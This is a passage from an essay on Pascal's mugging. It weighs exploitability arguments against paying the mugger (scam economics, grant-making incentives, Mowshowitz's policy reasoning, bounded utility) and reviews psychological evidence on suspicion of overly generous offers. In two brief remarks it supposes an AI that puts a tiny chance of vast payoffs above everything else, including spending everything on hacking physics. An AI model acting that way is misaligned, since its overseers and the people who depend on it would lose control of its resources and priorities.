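| A minute in the street | 12 cents | 1 in 41 | 1 in 414,000 |
| An automated message | 0.0008 cents | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 6.25 billion |

So the doubt is reasonable when a mugger asks for five dollars in person, but it fails when he can send the request to a mailing list. If one recipient in 10,000 paid, a million messages would cost him $8 and bring in $500.

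The mugger's profit also depends heavily on how much he asks for. In Yudkowsky's story he asks for $5, but an agent who pays that for an extreme payoff will pay $50,000 for a slightly more extreme one, if she has it. At that price even a mugger who approaches people in the street makes money, since 10,000 conversations cost him about $1,200 and one of them brings in $50,000. He could also ask for $5 first and come back for more. Herley notes that people who have fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a related one that offers to recover the money they lost. Likewise, the mugger learns from the first payment which of the 10,000 people to visit again.

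After sending the emails in a Nigerian scam, the scammer has to correspond with everyone who replies, often at length, and many of them back out before sending any money. Herley uses this to explain why so many of the emails name a country that people already associate with fraud. Of the emails on a website that collects them, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. An obviously suspicious story puts off most readers before they can waste the scammer's time, and those who still reply are the most likely to pay.

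By the same logic, the absurdity of Pascal's mugging would help the mugger. Suppose he messages a million people, 100 of whom would pay him $5, and each reply costs him $2 to handle. A believable message gets 10,000 replies, including all 100 payers, and he spends $20,000 on replies to collect $500. A message about magic powers from outside the Matrix gets only 200 replies, 90 from payers and 110 from people who want to argue. He spends $400 on the replies and $8 on sending the messages, and collects $450, for a profit of $42.

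Nobody has shown that the filter works this way in practice. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the kinds of emails people send but didn't find out which kinds succeed. Beginners may send most of the Nigerian emails and earn almost nothing, while a few scammers with better stories do well. This is a fair criticism of Herley's answer to the question in the title, but it doesn't affect the break-even condition, which is only arithmetic.

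Herley's model also partly supports the doubters. When an attempt is too expensive to make on everybody, the attacker has to select promising targets, and he must first find many of them to learn how to recognise them. If they are rare, he cannot find enough to learn from. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker gains 100 times his costs from each success and can tell viable from non-viable targets 90% of the time. When the share of viable targets falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million, the number he can profitably attack falls by a factor of about 1,000.

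Bad luck can also ruin a mugger before he finds one of the rare people who maximise expected utility. If about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and wins him 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, he has a 37% chance of finding nobody in his first 1,000 attempts. At $20 an attempt, he would then be $20,000 in debt and unable to tell whether he had been unlucky or had misjudged the whole scheme, so he would probably give up.

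People are also harder to exploit when they have different weaknesses. Herley calculates that if vulnerable people are split into 20 kinds, each needing a different attack, the share who become victims can fall from 34% to about 2%. People who believe in different gods or conspiracies have some of this protection. Agents who maximize expected utility with no upper bound on utility have much less, because the mugger can use the same method on all of them, promising more of whatever each one values.

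These results suggest that an agent who would pay is fairly safe for now, mainly because there are so few like her. Herley concludes that many attacks pose no economic threat when victims are rare enough. Other people's suspicion makes mugging unprofitable, which protects her much as vaccinated classmates protect an unvaccinated child. If many people began to reason as she does, sending the messages would become profitable. The absence of muggers is therefore poor evidence that a whole population could safely give up its suspicion.

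Someone could also exploit such an agent without seeking a profit. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky worried about a philosopher who tries the argument on an AI as a joke. If the AI put a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives above everything else, the result would be just as serious as if the philosopher had wanted money.

### Donors who reward large claims

Exploiters have little trouble finding a victim when the agent is an institution that gives money away. A grant-making foundation publishes its criteria and invites strangers to apply. If an application takes $2,000 worth of work and a successful one brings in $1 million, applying is profitable on average as long as more than one application in 500 succeeds.

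Suppose the foundation takes each applicant's figures at face value and funds whichever proposal has the highest expected number of lives saved. One charity has run careful trials and can show that $1 million will save 200 lives. Another has no evidence, but says that $1 million has a one in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 10 billion people. By its own figures, the second charity would save 1,000 lives in expectation, so it gets the money.

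The other applicants will learn from this. A charity can double the number of lives it claims to save by editing a sentence in its application, but to double the number it actually saves, it has to raise more money or find a better treatment. It also has a reason to stop running trials, because a trial showing that it saves 200 lives could prevent it from claiming a small chance of saving billions. After a few rounds, the foundation will be choosing among the applicants who are best at describing enormous payoffs.

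A foundation that always funds the project with the highest claimed expected payoff can lose its money to overoptimistic applicants even if none of them lies. Honest applicants also make mistakes about very small probabilities, and an error by a factor of 1,000 is easy to make and hard to detect. The foundation will therefore tend to pick the applicants who have erred most in their own favour.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a more troubling version. The mugger uses research on existential risk, the risk of events such as human extinction that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, to exploit a descendant of Pascal who maximises expected utility. He claims no magic powers, relying instead on plausible facts about how much the future could contain and realistic estimates of the tiny probability that an everyday action will affect it.

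That makes him harder to dismiss than a stranger in an alley. He didn't invent the size of the payoff, and he can't raise it whenever his listener hesitates, because she can look up the research. But if almost anything she does has some tiny chance of affecting the long-term future, he can still apply the argument to whichever everyday action suits him. He can leave out the others, including any that would do more good with less sacrifice from her. She could check all his figures, find them reasonable, and still end up doing what he wanted.

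## Does the cost of being exploited outweigh the promised payoff?

The main objection to refusing the mugger on grounds of exploitability is that an exploiter can take only what the agent has but can promise any payoff. An agent with unbounded utility already takes the loss of her wallet into account when she decides whether to pay. If paying will lose her a thousand wallets instead of one, the loss is bigger but still finite, and a large enough promise outweighs it.

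Suppose a woman will have $5 million to give away over her lifetime, and she knows a charity that saves one life for every $5,000, so her money can save 1,000 lives. Suppose also that if she pays one mugger, others will hear of it and keep coming until they have taken every dollar. She would then be unable to save those 1,000 lives. The first mugger promises to save 10^60 lives, and she thinks there is a 10^−40 chance that he will do it. His offer is worth 10^60 × 10^−40 = 10^20 lives in expectation, which is 10^17 times the 1,000 lives she would lose by being exploited.

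Exploitation on a larger scale doesn't change the result. If her example led all 8 billion people alive to give up as much as she did, the loss would be 8 trillion lives, and the offer would still be worth 12.5 million times that. If she thought paying would somehow prevent 10^30 people from ever living, a promise of 10^60 lives would no longer be enough, but at the same odds a promise of more than 10^70 would be. In general, if K is the largest loss exploitation could cause and p is the chance that the mugger will deliver, he has to promise more than K/p. The threat of exploitation raises the loss she must weigh from c to K, which the mugger can offset by promising more lives.

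Rupert wanted an agent to count this vulnerability against an argument even if nobody was likely to exploit it. But the agent pays even when the calculation treats exploitation as certain.

The same reasoning applies to a delay. If there is one chance in a billion that the mugger will walk away while she thinks, waiting loses 10^11 lives in expectation. Thinking can save at most 1,000 lives, by protecting her money. She has a reason to wait only if more thought might improve her chance of an enormous payoff, perhaps by leading her to someone with a better claim to magic powers. So for an agent with unbounded utility, the risk of exploitation alone doesn't justify even taking longer to think.

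### Shah's change of mind

This objection changed the mind of Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a weekly newsletter on AI alignment. In the issue of 16 July 2018, five days after Rupert's post, Shah argued against paying the mugger because it leaves you open to exploitation. Alex Mennen, who had also written about the mugging, then pointed him to an earlier essay that made the same argument. Shah knew the essay but hadn't seen the comments under it, which argued that even continual exploitation in the real world isn't bad enough to cancel the huge payoff if the mugger is telling the truth.

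A week after his first remark, Shah wrote that the comments had convinced him that non-exploitability couldn't justify refusing to pay. He did not conclude that people should pay, and he summed up his view of the whole problem with a drawing of a shrug.

### Guns and bananas

In a 2017 essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that an agent deciding whether to pay should evaluate the policy she is choosing rather than the single payment, because other people respond to policies. Robbers carry guns because people hand over their wallets at gunpoint, and they would carry bananas if people also handed over their wallets to anyone pointing a banana.

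Mowshowitz relies here on functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would be best, given that other people may predict that output and other agents may be running much the same procedure. Under the rival causal decision theory, she asks what this particular act will cause. Mowshowitz thinks people often slip back into the causal question without noticing, for example when they ask what difference one vote could make.

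He proposes that if an agent's only reason to believe in a payoff of 3↑↑↑↑3 lives is that somebody said so, she should treat it exactly as she would treat a payoff of 3↑↑↑3. Otherwise, he argues, anybody could control her by talking, and he considers this far more important than the chance of meeting someone with real magic powers. He would still care much more about saving 20,000 birds than 2,000 if the figures came from mathematics he could check, but not if a pamphlet designer had made them up.

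The choice of policy affects the calculation. Suppose an agent known to refuse will receive one extreme offer in her life, from a stranger with a 10^−16 chance of being genuine. If she is known to pay $5, another 9,999 strangers will also approach her, all of them frauds she can't tell apart from the first, so each stranger has only a 10^−20 chance of being genuine. Paying them all costs $50,000 instead of $5, and her chance of the reward is still 10^−16. At $5,000 a life, paying only the first stranger would be worthwhile for a promise of more than 10^13 lives, but the policy of paying is worthwhile only for a promise of more than 10^17.

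The mugger can make up the difference by promising 10,000 times as many lives. So many frauds could also come that her money would run out before she reached the genuine stranger. With $5 million, she can pay a million people $5 each. If a billion came in random order, she would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching him, so he would have to promise more than 10^22 lives, which a mugger could easily do.

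A policy of rewarding large numbers also makes them more suspicious, because a fraud will name whatever figure works, while an honest speaker can promise only what he can deliver. But this can lower the agent's confidence only so far. At worst, every fraud names the same figure, and she must multiply the odds that the speaker is honest by the chance that an honest speaker would have named it. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, odds of 10^−16 become 10^−19, and the mugger can compensate by adding three zeros to the promised payoff. To be safe against every possible figure, she would have to believe that the chance of an honest speaker offering V shrinks at least as fast as V grows. The number of frauds gives her no reason to believe this, because it is a claim about honest speakers.

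### Why Mowshowitz pays when the sky opens

Mowshowitz was replying to *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), in which Yudkowsky tells a new version of his story. A poorly dressed man on the street offers to use his powers as a "Matrix Lord" to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10^100) for five dollars. The agent refuses, saying that the probability of her having so large an effect is below one in a googolplex. The man then snaps his fingers, and a giant silhouette of himself appears in the sky. She refuses again, because no evidence she could ever see would raise so low a probability enough to matter. Yudkowsky's point is that an agent with such extreme priors would have to ignore even overwhelming evidence.

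Mowshowitz also refuses at first, but he pays once the sky opens, because the man no longer has anything to gain by cheating him. Someone who can tear open the sky can get as many dollars as he wants in easier ways, and the display must cost him more than $5. Ordinary frauds therefore can't exploit a policy of paying people who open the sky. Mowshowitz still doesn't believe the man, and thinks it more likely that he himself is dreaming, hypnotised or mad. He admits that a Matrix Lord might lie for some other reason, such as to win a bet with another Matrix Lord, but he thinks it would be crazy to refuse five dollars because of that.

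He adds that the show alone would be worth more than five dollars. That makes the example less useful as a test, because someone who would buy a ticket for the show needs no decision theory to justify paying. The test would be better if the man asked for $50,000.

A reader of the essay pointed out that the display changes the probabilities too. Many strangers who want money tell tall stories, so a tall story does little to distinguish a Matrix Lord from a beggar, but hardly any beggars can open the sky. The display therefore gives the agent an ordinary reason to take the man more seriously, whatever her policy might encourage others to do.

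People probably have some reason for refusing besides the fear of being exploited. Suppose the man offers no evidence and asks the agent to burn a five-dollar bill, which would benefit nobody. Burning the money seems as foolish as handing it over. Mowshowitz could reply that a policy of burning money on request would attract pranksters, but few people would go to much trouble for that, and burning the money would seem just as foolish on an island with no pranksters.

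### Do the costs all lie in the ordinary world?

One commenter on the essay objected that Mowshowitz's reasons for refusing all concern consequences in the ordinary world, where the agent will meet more liars or have to pay repeatedly. The commenter argued that a tiny probability of saving a googolplex of lives vastly outweighs these consequences, unless the agent applies a leverage penalty or something like it.

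Suppose a policy of paying would lose 10^60 lives, and the chance of the man being a Matrix Lord is only 10^−1,000. Multiplying the promised googolplex by that probability removes 1,000 of its 10^100 zeros, and dividing by the 10^60 lives lost removes another 60. The expected payoff is still larger than the loss by a factor with almost 10^100 zeros.

The comparison with armed robbery obscures this difference in scale. Someone who gives in to a gunman saves her own life, but her policy of giving in attracts more robbers, who take wallets and perhaps some lives. These gains and losses are roughly the same size, so whether the policy is worthwhile can depend on how many robbers it attracts. There will never be enough false Matrix Lords for the losses to them to outweigh the promised payoff.

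Another commenter argued that someone who would pay the mugger if there were no frauds would look for a compromise rather than refuse everyone. She might pay unless a mugger asked for too much or too many had already come. But if she really valued 3↑↑↑3 lives at 3↑↑↑3 times the value of one, she would keep paying until she was broke, then try to get more money as desperately as a heroin addict, because the tiny chance that one of the muggers was genuine would outweigh everything else.

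Mowshowitz accepted that the objection needed an answer and offered several, based on agents in other worlds, the time at which he chose his policy, and a very low initial probability.

### Agents in other worlds

Mowshowitz's reasons for refusing to pay extend beyond this world. If he decides to pay, so do all the other agents who reason as he does, including people in the worlds he is supposedly being asked to save and perhaps the Matrix Lords themselves. If the Matrix Lords had spent their own industrial age swindling one another with stories about Matrix Lords, they might never have built the Matrix, and then he wouldn't exist. An enormous potential loss therefore counts against paying.

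But having many agents who decide alike doesn't by itself favour refusing. If 10^60 agents reason the same way and each hears the same offer, their shared policy of paying costs 10^60 × c and has an expected payoff of 10^60 × pV. The cost and the expected payoff grow by the same factor, so the answer still depends on whether pV is greater than c.

The story about the Matrix Lords' history avoids this by adding a loss that no gain matches. But the opposite story is also possible. Perhaps the Matrix Lords could build the Matrix only because they trusted strangers with strange offers, in which case a policy of refusing would have prevented it. With payoffs this large, a tiny difference in probability between the two stories would determine which policy is better, and Mowshowitz gives no way of estimating that difference. Hiller and Hasan's "many muggers" reply has a similar problem, because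 it works only if the rival possibilities are symmetric.

His better argument is that the people in all these worlds can't all get the chance to save vast numbers of others. Suppose a genuine offer saves V people, and each of them also hears a similar offer. At most about one offer in V can be genuine, because there aren't enough people for everyone to save V of them. So p is at most 1/V, and pV is at most one life. If the agent also thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that any such offer is ever genuine, the mugger's promise is worth at most a millionth of a life to her. At $5,000 a life, that is half a cent, so she keeps her five dollars.

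This argument defeats the mugger, however large a number he names. But it is a form of the leverage penalty, and it would be just as good if nobody ever tried to exploit anyone. It also fails against some muggers, such as Bostrom's, who promises the happy days to Pascal himself, so there is no large group of beneficiaries with offers of their own.

### A policy fixed before the offer

Mowshowitz also says that he chose his decision policy before he met any mugger, when he gave little weight to the possibility of a real Matrix Lord and a lot to the possibility that people would be crazy or lie to him. When someone then claims to be a Matrix Lord, his probability that the claim is true rises sharply, but he sticks to his policy until he sees the sky open.

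*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) examines whether planning ahead protects an agent from exploitation. In its continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the wonderful deal he has just made, and Arnauld warns him that a notorious gang is using the same method on people like him. Pascal thinks this is good news, because he expects to gain from every mugger he meets.

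Arnauld asks Pascal to make a plan before he meets the next mugger, and Pascal agrees to stick to it even if he later changes his mind. Pascal doesn't know what the next mugger will look like, so he doesn't know whether he will put the probability that the mugger is honest at 10^−12, 10^−20 or something else. But he can already work out what probability he ought to assign for each possible appearance. The mugger will then promise enough happy days to make paying worthwhile at that probability. Accepting therefore has a positive expected value in every situation, so the best plan is to accept every time.

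This result shows that deciding in advance makes no difference by itself. If Russell's Pascal updates his probabilities correctly and his values stay the same, he has no reason to plan to refuse an offer he would accept in the alley. The result doesn't refute the claim that paying attracts frauds, because this Pascal can't affect how many muggers he meets.

Arnauld's next suggestion is that Pascal might not update correctly. This matters because the gang sets its promises by the probability Pascal reports, so a small mistake can turn a bad offer into one that looks good. Suppose that half of all muggers look like men with a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half like men with a 10^−20 chance. Pascal can't tell which kind he has met, but in the alley he will think that he can. The average probability is about 5 × 10^−17, and each mugger offers what Pascal will see as a 50% return:

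- If Pascal guesses 10^−16, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days. At the average probability they are worth only 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse.
- If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days. They are worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to accept.

Pascal should therefore turn down the mugger who seems more trustworthy and pay the one who seems less so, which he calls bizarre. This happens because the shifty-looking mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, even though Pascal learns nothing from his looks. The correction also doesn't protect Pascal from generous muggers. When he guesses a probability of 10^−16, he is too optimistic by a factor of about 2, so an apparent return of 100 times the price is really about 50 times, and he should still pay.

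Larger errors justify a larger correction. Arnauld points out that someone who is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of ten will, on average, overestimate. If the true probability is 10^−15 and the estimates 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 are equally likely, the average estimate is 3.7 × 10^−15. But Pascal's correction for his own errors is always finite, so the mugger can overcome it by promising enough.

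### A very low prior

Mowshowitz's remaining claim is that his probability for a genuine Matrix Lord really was negligible when he chose his policy. He thinks that hearing someone claim to be one is enough to raise it from something like 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 to a number that can be written in more ordinary notation, and that the hole in the sky raises it again. He knows that these probabilities are inconsistent, but says a person with limited computing power can't avoid some inconsistency, and he sees no reason to abandon his policy because of it.

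The inconsistency affects the probability on which the policy depends. Mowshowitz guessed that there was at least a 1 in 10 chance of someone trying the mugging on him within a year, just for fun. If he would give the claim a probability of 10^−20 on hearing it, he should already think there is at least a 1/10 × 10^−20 = 10^−21 chance of meeting a genuine Matrix Lord that year. He can work this out before he chooses a policy, and 10^−21 is far too high to ignore when the payoff is a googolplex of lives.

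He could restore consistency by keeping his probability negligible even after he hears the claim. But if it starts at 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3 and he updates it correctly, it will still be negligible after he sees the hole in the sky, and he becomes the stubborn agent in *Pascal's Muggle*. To refuse the beggar but pay the man who opens the sky, he needs a probability low enough to ignore beforehand but high enough for the evidence to make it significant. When the payoff is this large, a consistent agent with unbounded utility can't follow that policy unless she has some other reason to pay, such as enjoying the spectacle.

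### When exploitation is a good reason to refuse

Exploitation can decide the matter when the promise has a limit. Suppose the woman with $5 million values every life saved equally up to a trillion (10^12), but thinks nothing could be better than that. A $5 payment costs her a thousandth of a life. If she pays, frauds will eventually take the rest of her money, so a policy of paying everyone costs 1,000 lives. Let p be the chance that the first mugger is genuine. The most he can offer her is p × 10^12 lives:

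| Chance that he is genuine | Most his promise can be worth | If she counts only the $5 | If she counts all later losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 0.0001 lives | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10^−10 | 100 lives | Pay | Refuse |
| 10^−8 | 10,000 lives | Pay | Pay |

The exploitation argument changes her decision only when p is between 10^−15 and 10^−9. In that range a single payment looks worthwhile, but a policy of making such payments is a bad one. She doesn't need the argument at 10^−16, because the promise is worth less than five dollars, and the argument fails at 10^−8, because the promise is worth more than everything the frauds could take.

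Even then, the commenter's compromise, with a limit on what she pays, could be better than refusing everyone. If she pays $5 once in her life and never again, few frauds will bother competing for it. At odds of 10^−10, she would be giving up a thousandth of a life for something worth up to 100 lives. This works only if she keeps to the limit when the next mugger makes an equally attractive offer, and everyone else knows that she will. If she can't manage that, she is better off refusing everyone from the start.

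A ceiling on utility protects her only if it is low enough. In the example with a 10^−40 chance of saving 10^60 lives, the threat of losing 1,000 lives to exploiters would make her refuse only if her ceiling were below 10^43. An agent with a ceiling of 10^60 would still pay the mugger, even though her utility is bounded. Bounded utility is sufficient to reject the mugging only if the bound is small compared with K/p, which is 10^43 here, although one reader told Mowshowitz that realising one's utility is bounded is enough.

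A ceiling on value can also help when the agent's money might have achieved something as good as the mugger's best promise. Suppose that keeping her $5 million gives her a 10^−12 chance of bringing about an outcome at the ceiling, perhaps by funding some important discovery, while paying the mugger gives her a 10^−16 chance of one. Paying would then lose her 10,000 times as much expected value as the mugger can offer. The ceiling prevents him from reversing this by promising something more than 10,000 times better, so she only has to compare the two probabilities.

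Mowshowitz agrees that bounded utility would solve the problem for him, but he doesn't want to rely on it. He doubts that his utility should be very bounded, and he is also considering an AI that acts for a group of people. Even if each person's utility is bounded, the group's total may not be, because the group can grow. If each person can contribute at most 100 units, a mugger who wants to promise 10^60 units can offer to create 10^58 flourishing people.

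Another reader replied that people who don't exist yet have no say in the design of such an AI. They matter to the design only as far as living people care about them, and living people's bounded utilities already include that concern. If the AI adds up the utilities of 8 billion living people, each capped at 100 units, the total can't exceed 800 billion units, however many new people the mugger offers to create. How useful the exploitation argument is to such an agent therefore depends partly on whether creating more people can make the world better without limit, which is a question in population ethics.

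Even if utility has no upper limit, the cost of being exploited can outweigh the promised payoff when nobody can adjust that payoff to suit the argument. Russell's Arnauld distinguishes the theoretical puzzle from a practical problem for people who want to do good. They may have to choose between giving out nets that protect children from deadly fevers and funding a speculative project that would benefit far more people if it worked. Nobody in that case raises the promised payoff whenever they hesitate, so a finite correction for exploitation can be large enough to change their choice.

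The foundation that gives its money to whichever charity claims the most is in this position if it can determine the size of the catastrophe independently. It was choosing between a charity that could show it would save 200 lives and one that claimed it would save 1,000 in expectation. If the foundation knows that its policy encourages applicants to exaggerate tiny probabilities tenfold, it should value the second proposal at 100 lives and fund the first. An applicant could get around this only by claiming a larger catastrophe, and there aren't enough people alive for him to exaggerate its size by many orders of magnitude.

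## Did natural selection make people suspicious of such arguments?

Most people refuse Pascal's mugger before they can explain why. Rupert suggests that the mugger's reasoning may feel suspicious to them because natural selection favoured people who were wary of such arguments. Rupert calls this "not hard to imagine" but gives no evidence for it.

In his essay on the mugging, Mowshowitz thinks evolution may have protected people from muggers through scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little more about many victims than about one. A single child is probably real, but ten thousand may exist only in somebody's story. If a listener's concern hardly grows with the number of victims, a mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

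If Rupert is right, people should become warier as the promise grows, whereas if Mowshowitz is right, the increase should barely affect them, because the extra victims add almost nothing to their concern. That concern would have to level off completely, though. If it rose by one unit for every extra digit in the number of victims, a mugger who named 3↑↑↑↑3 would still win easily.

One reader of the essay doubted this because our ancestors probably never heard claims about vast numbers of people, so being suspicious of such claims would not have helped them. The reader also pointed out that scope insensitivity starts at two victims, since charities raise more with a picture of one child than with pictures of two or eight. The reader attributed this more to how connected a donor feels to the recipient, perhaps because a single person is more likely to return the favour.

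Mowshowitz replied that each doubt resolves the other, because our ancestors often had to deal with two people in need, and a general protection that evolved for two would also apply to a thousand. This is possible, since a man who says he has two hungry children instead of one can ask for twice as much food. But in a band of a few dozen people, everybody would know how many children he had.

### Why listeners need to be wary

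Natural selection could have made people suspicious even if no one named a huge number. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. Listeners want the truth, but a speaker does best by saying whatever will have the effect he wants, true or false. If listeners believed everything, speakers would take advantage of them until listening no longer benefited them. People still communicate constantly, so Sperber and colleagues infer that vigilance evolved together with the ability to communicate. They describe several of their assumptions as speculative.

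The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned the theory's basic claims. Sperber (2013) replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. If so, most people's honesty is not evidence that vigilance is unnecessary.

Children become vigilant early. According to studies that Sperber and colleagues review, infants of 16 months notice when somebody uses a familiar word wrongly, and two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and have been right before. By four, children can predict that a dishonest person will give them false information. We would expect this if natural selection had prepared people to be wary, but by age four children have also had plenty of time to learn that people lie.

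Some of these judgments are also fast enough to come before any reasons. In one experiment, trustworthiness ratings from people who saw a face for a tenth of a second had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings from people who could look for as long as they liked. But people are bad at telling from a speaker's behaviour whether he is lying, even when they have training and the liar is three years old. A listener therefore has to rely on other clues, such as what the speaker stands to gain and whether his claim fits what she already believes.

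Sperber and colleagues give the example of a drunk in the street who says there is a white elephant around the corner. The listener rejects the claim as untrue, and therefore as irrelevant to her, and walks on. She would probably dismiss Pascal's mugger in the same way, without putting his chance of being honest at 1 in 10 quadrillion and then having to decide what to do about it. So vigilance may protect people from the mugger by keeping them from doing the calculation, much as a probability cutoff would.

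Vigilance gives less protection against arguments that people think of themselves. Hugo Mercier and Sperber, who worked together on the theory, have argued that the main function of reasoning is to find arguments that will convince others and to judge the arguments others make. This would explain why people look mostly for evidence that supports what they already believe, but check other people's claims more carefully. If that is right, someone might reject a stranger's extreme-payoff argument but accept the same argument if she thought of it herself. People's suspicion would then not extend to cases like Rupert's example of an AI that decides, without any mugger, to spend everything on hacking the laws of physics.

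### Offers that are too generous

Bostrom's mugger makes an offer that is far too good, and there is direct evidence that such offers put people off. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. A phantom cost is a hidden drawback that people imagine to explain why an offer is so generous. The researchers expect people to imagine one when people normally look after their own interests in that kind of deal, the person making the offer seems not to, and nothing else explains why.

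In the first experiment, a student approached people sitting alone on a university campus and offered them a leftover cookie. He also offered some of them two dollars to eat it. About 39% of those offered just the cookie ate it, compared with about 21% of those also offered money. Many people said afterwards that they had thought something was wrong with the cookies.

The other experiments used imaginary situations, in which participants rated how willing they would be to accept. These are some of the results:

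| Situation | Ordinary offer | Very generous offer |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a stranger's cookie (share who did) | Cookie only: 39.4% | Cookie and $2: 20.5% |
| Let a stranger into the building (−3 to +3) | No payment: −0.41 | $100: −2.16 |
| Take a construction job (−10 to +10) | $15 an hour: 4.09 | $960 an hour: 0.58 |
| Take a cleaning job in Iran (1 to 7) | 5,000 toman an hour: 5.01 | 100,000 toman an hour: 4.50 |
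| Take a cheap flight (−10 to +10) | $205: 5.26 | $15: −1.07 |

People became keener on the construction job as the wage rose from $5 to $35 an hour, and then less keen as it rose to $960, so they did not simply dislike generosity. An eight-hour day at $960 an hour would pay $7,560 more than one at the usual $15. Someone who valued money at face value and still preferred the job at the usual wage would have to expect hidden costs of more than that difference. The hidden costs people described were mostly harm from other people, such as poison, robbery and kidnapping.

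This supports Rupert's version of the conjecture better than Mowshowitz's, because participants still cared about the extra money. They said higher wages made them more excited, but they also became more suspicious, and above a certain wage their suspicion grew faster than their excitement. In terms of the mugging, their confidence in the offer fell faster than its payoff grew.

But in these experiments the largest wage was only 64 times the usual one, and nobody offered a tiny chance of a vast reward. We can't tell from the results whether suspicion would grow enough to match a promise a quadrillion times larger. The reaction also varies between people. When a construction job paid $22 an hour instead of $15, people who generally distrusted others imagined significantly more hidden costs, but trusting people did not.

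An explanation makes people less suspicious. Participants were more willing to take the $15 flight after reading that its seats were small and uncomfortable (1.44 instead of −1.07), presumably because they no longer suspected a worse reason for the low price, such as frequent crashes. In another experiment, a woman offered $20 to anyone who would walk down a particular path in a park. People were more willing to do it if she said she was on a game show and would win if they did. A competent mugger would therefore explain his generosity. The Matrix Lord in *Pascal's Muggle* does this when he says he wants a video of the event for a debate at a decision theory conference.

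*Too good to be true* (2024) found that people also turn down free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, found that unreasonably generous offers from autonomous agents make people imagine more hidden costs. Vonasch and colleagues had expected robots to arouse less suspicion, at least among people who don't think robots have interests. If natural selection shaped this suspicion, it did so when only other people could make offers, yet the suspicion extends to machines.

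### People who take the long shot

Many people play lotteries, which they should avoid if they had an evolved aversion to tiny chances of large payoffs. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 72 people to choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 and a sure gain of 5. The two options had the same expected value, but 72% chose the gamble.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people make such choices because they often give small probabilities too much weight. In the formula they published in 1992, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%. If the formula held at one in a million, people would overweight the chance by a factor of about 220, which would make them easier to mug. But Kahneman and Tversky had fitted the formula to chances of 1% or more, and they thought that people may either exaggerate or ignore a very unlikely event, so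 the formula is a poor guide to Pascal's 10^−16.

The odds of winning real lotteries can be well below one in a million. The chance of winning the American Powerball jackpot is about 1 in 292 million, so when the jackpot is $100 million, a $2 ticket's expected jackpot winnings are only 34 cents. Millions of people buy tickets anyway. But they know that other buyers pay for the prize, and they can see that somebody eventually wins. Lotteries are therefore evidence against a general aversion to long shots, but are compatible with suspicion of unexplained generosity.

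*A qualitative exploration of using financial incentives to improve vaccination uptake* describes both reactions. Researchers in London offered teenage girls a one in ten chance of a £50 shopping voucher for returning a vaccination consent form. Most of those interviewed were happy with the prize, but some thought the offer felt like a hoax. When the interviewers asked about a £300 draw, the girls were enthusiastic. The larger prize was more attractive, perhaps because the girls had a fairly clear idea of who was offering it and why.

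Fraud victims who pay a stranger because they believe his promise of a fortune make a different mistake from Bostrom's Pascal, who pays while thinking the promise made to him is almost certainly false. These victims may therefore not count against the conjecture, though they seem to be stronger evidence against it. *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* found that whether people intended to respond to a scam depended strongly on how genuine, risky and beneficial they thought it was, whatever their age. This suggests that many victims aren't suspicious because they believe the swindler.

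Researchers looking for people who reason like Pascal would have to find those who answer offers they think are scams. The experiment in *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation* could identify them, because its participants read a letter and then reported separately whether they thought it was genuine and how likely they were to make contact.

Swindlers can also weaken a person's suspicion. *Mental States*, an interview study of people who lost money to mobile scams, distinguishes lasting influences, such as personality and motivation, from biases and emotions that the scam strengthens. Vonasch and colleagues add that greedy or desperate people may focus on the money and overlook the hidden costs. Selection need not have produced a perfect defence, and swindlers can profit even if it fails in only a few people.

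Religion is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Many religions promise eternal happiness or threaten eternal punishment, which are larger payoffs than any mugger offers, and they have spread to billions of people. If selection had made people suspicious of enormous payoffs as such, these promises and threats should have been among the hardest to spread.

Sperber and colleagues suggest that vigilance works mainly on what people hear face to face, and badly on ideas that spread through a whole population. Someone who hears the same doctrine from twenty neighbours may treat them as twenty independent sources, although they may all have got it from one preacher. A claim also becomes less reliable as it is passed along. If each person in a chain of ten has a 90% chance of getting it right, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. Believers may also revere a religious authority so much that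 they accept a saying they only half understand and trust that he knows what it means.

Groups can protect such beliefs further by keeping critics away. *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a community of believers that did not welcome dissent and in which even a neutral observer had trouble getting interviews. But people can belong to a religion because their neighbours do, without having weighed the promise of heaven against the effort of going to church. The success of religion is therefore good evidence that enormous promises don't always put people off, but much weaker evidence that people accept Pascal's calculation.

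Together, these cases suggest that people are suspicious of speakers whose motives they can't explain. A stranger in an alley arouses that suspicion, while a familiar priest usually doesn't, even if the priest promises more.

### Why two children can get less than one

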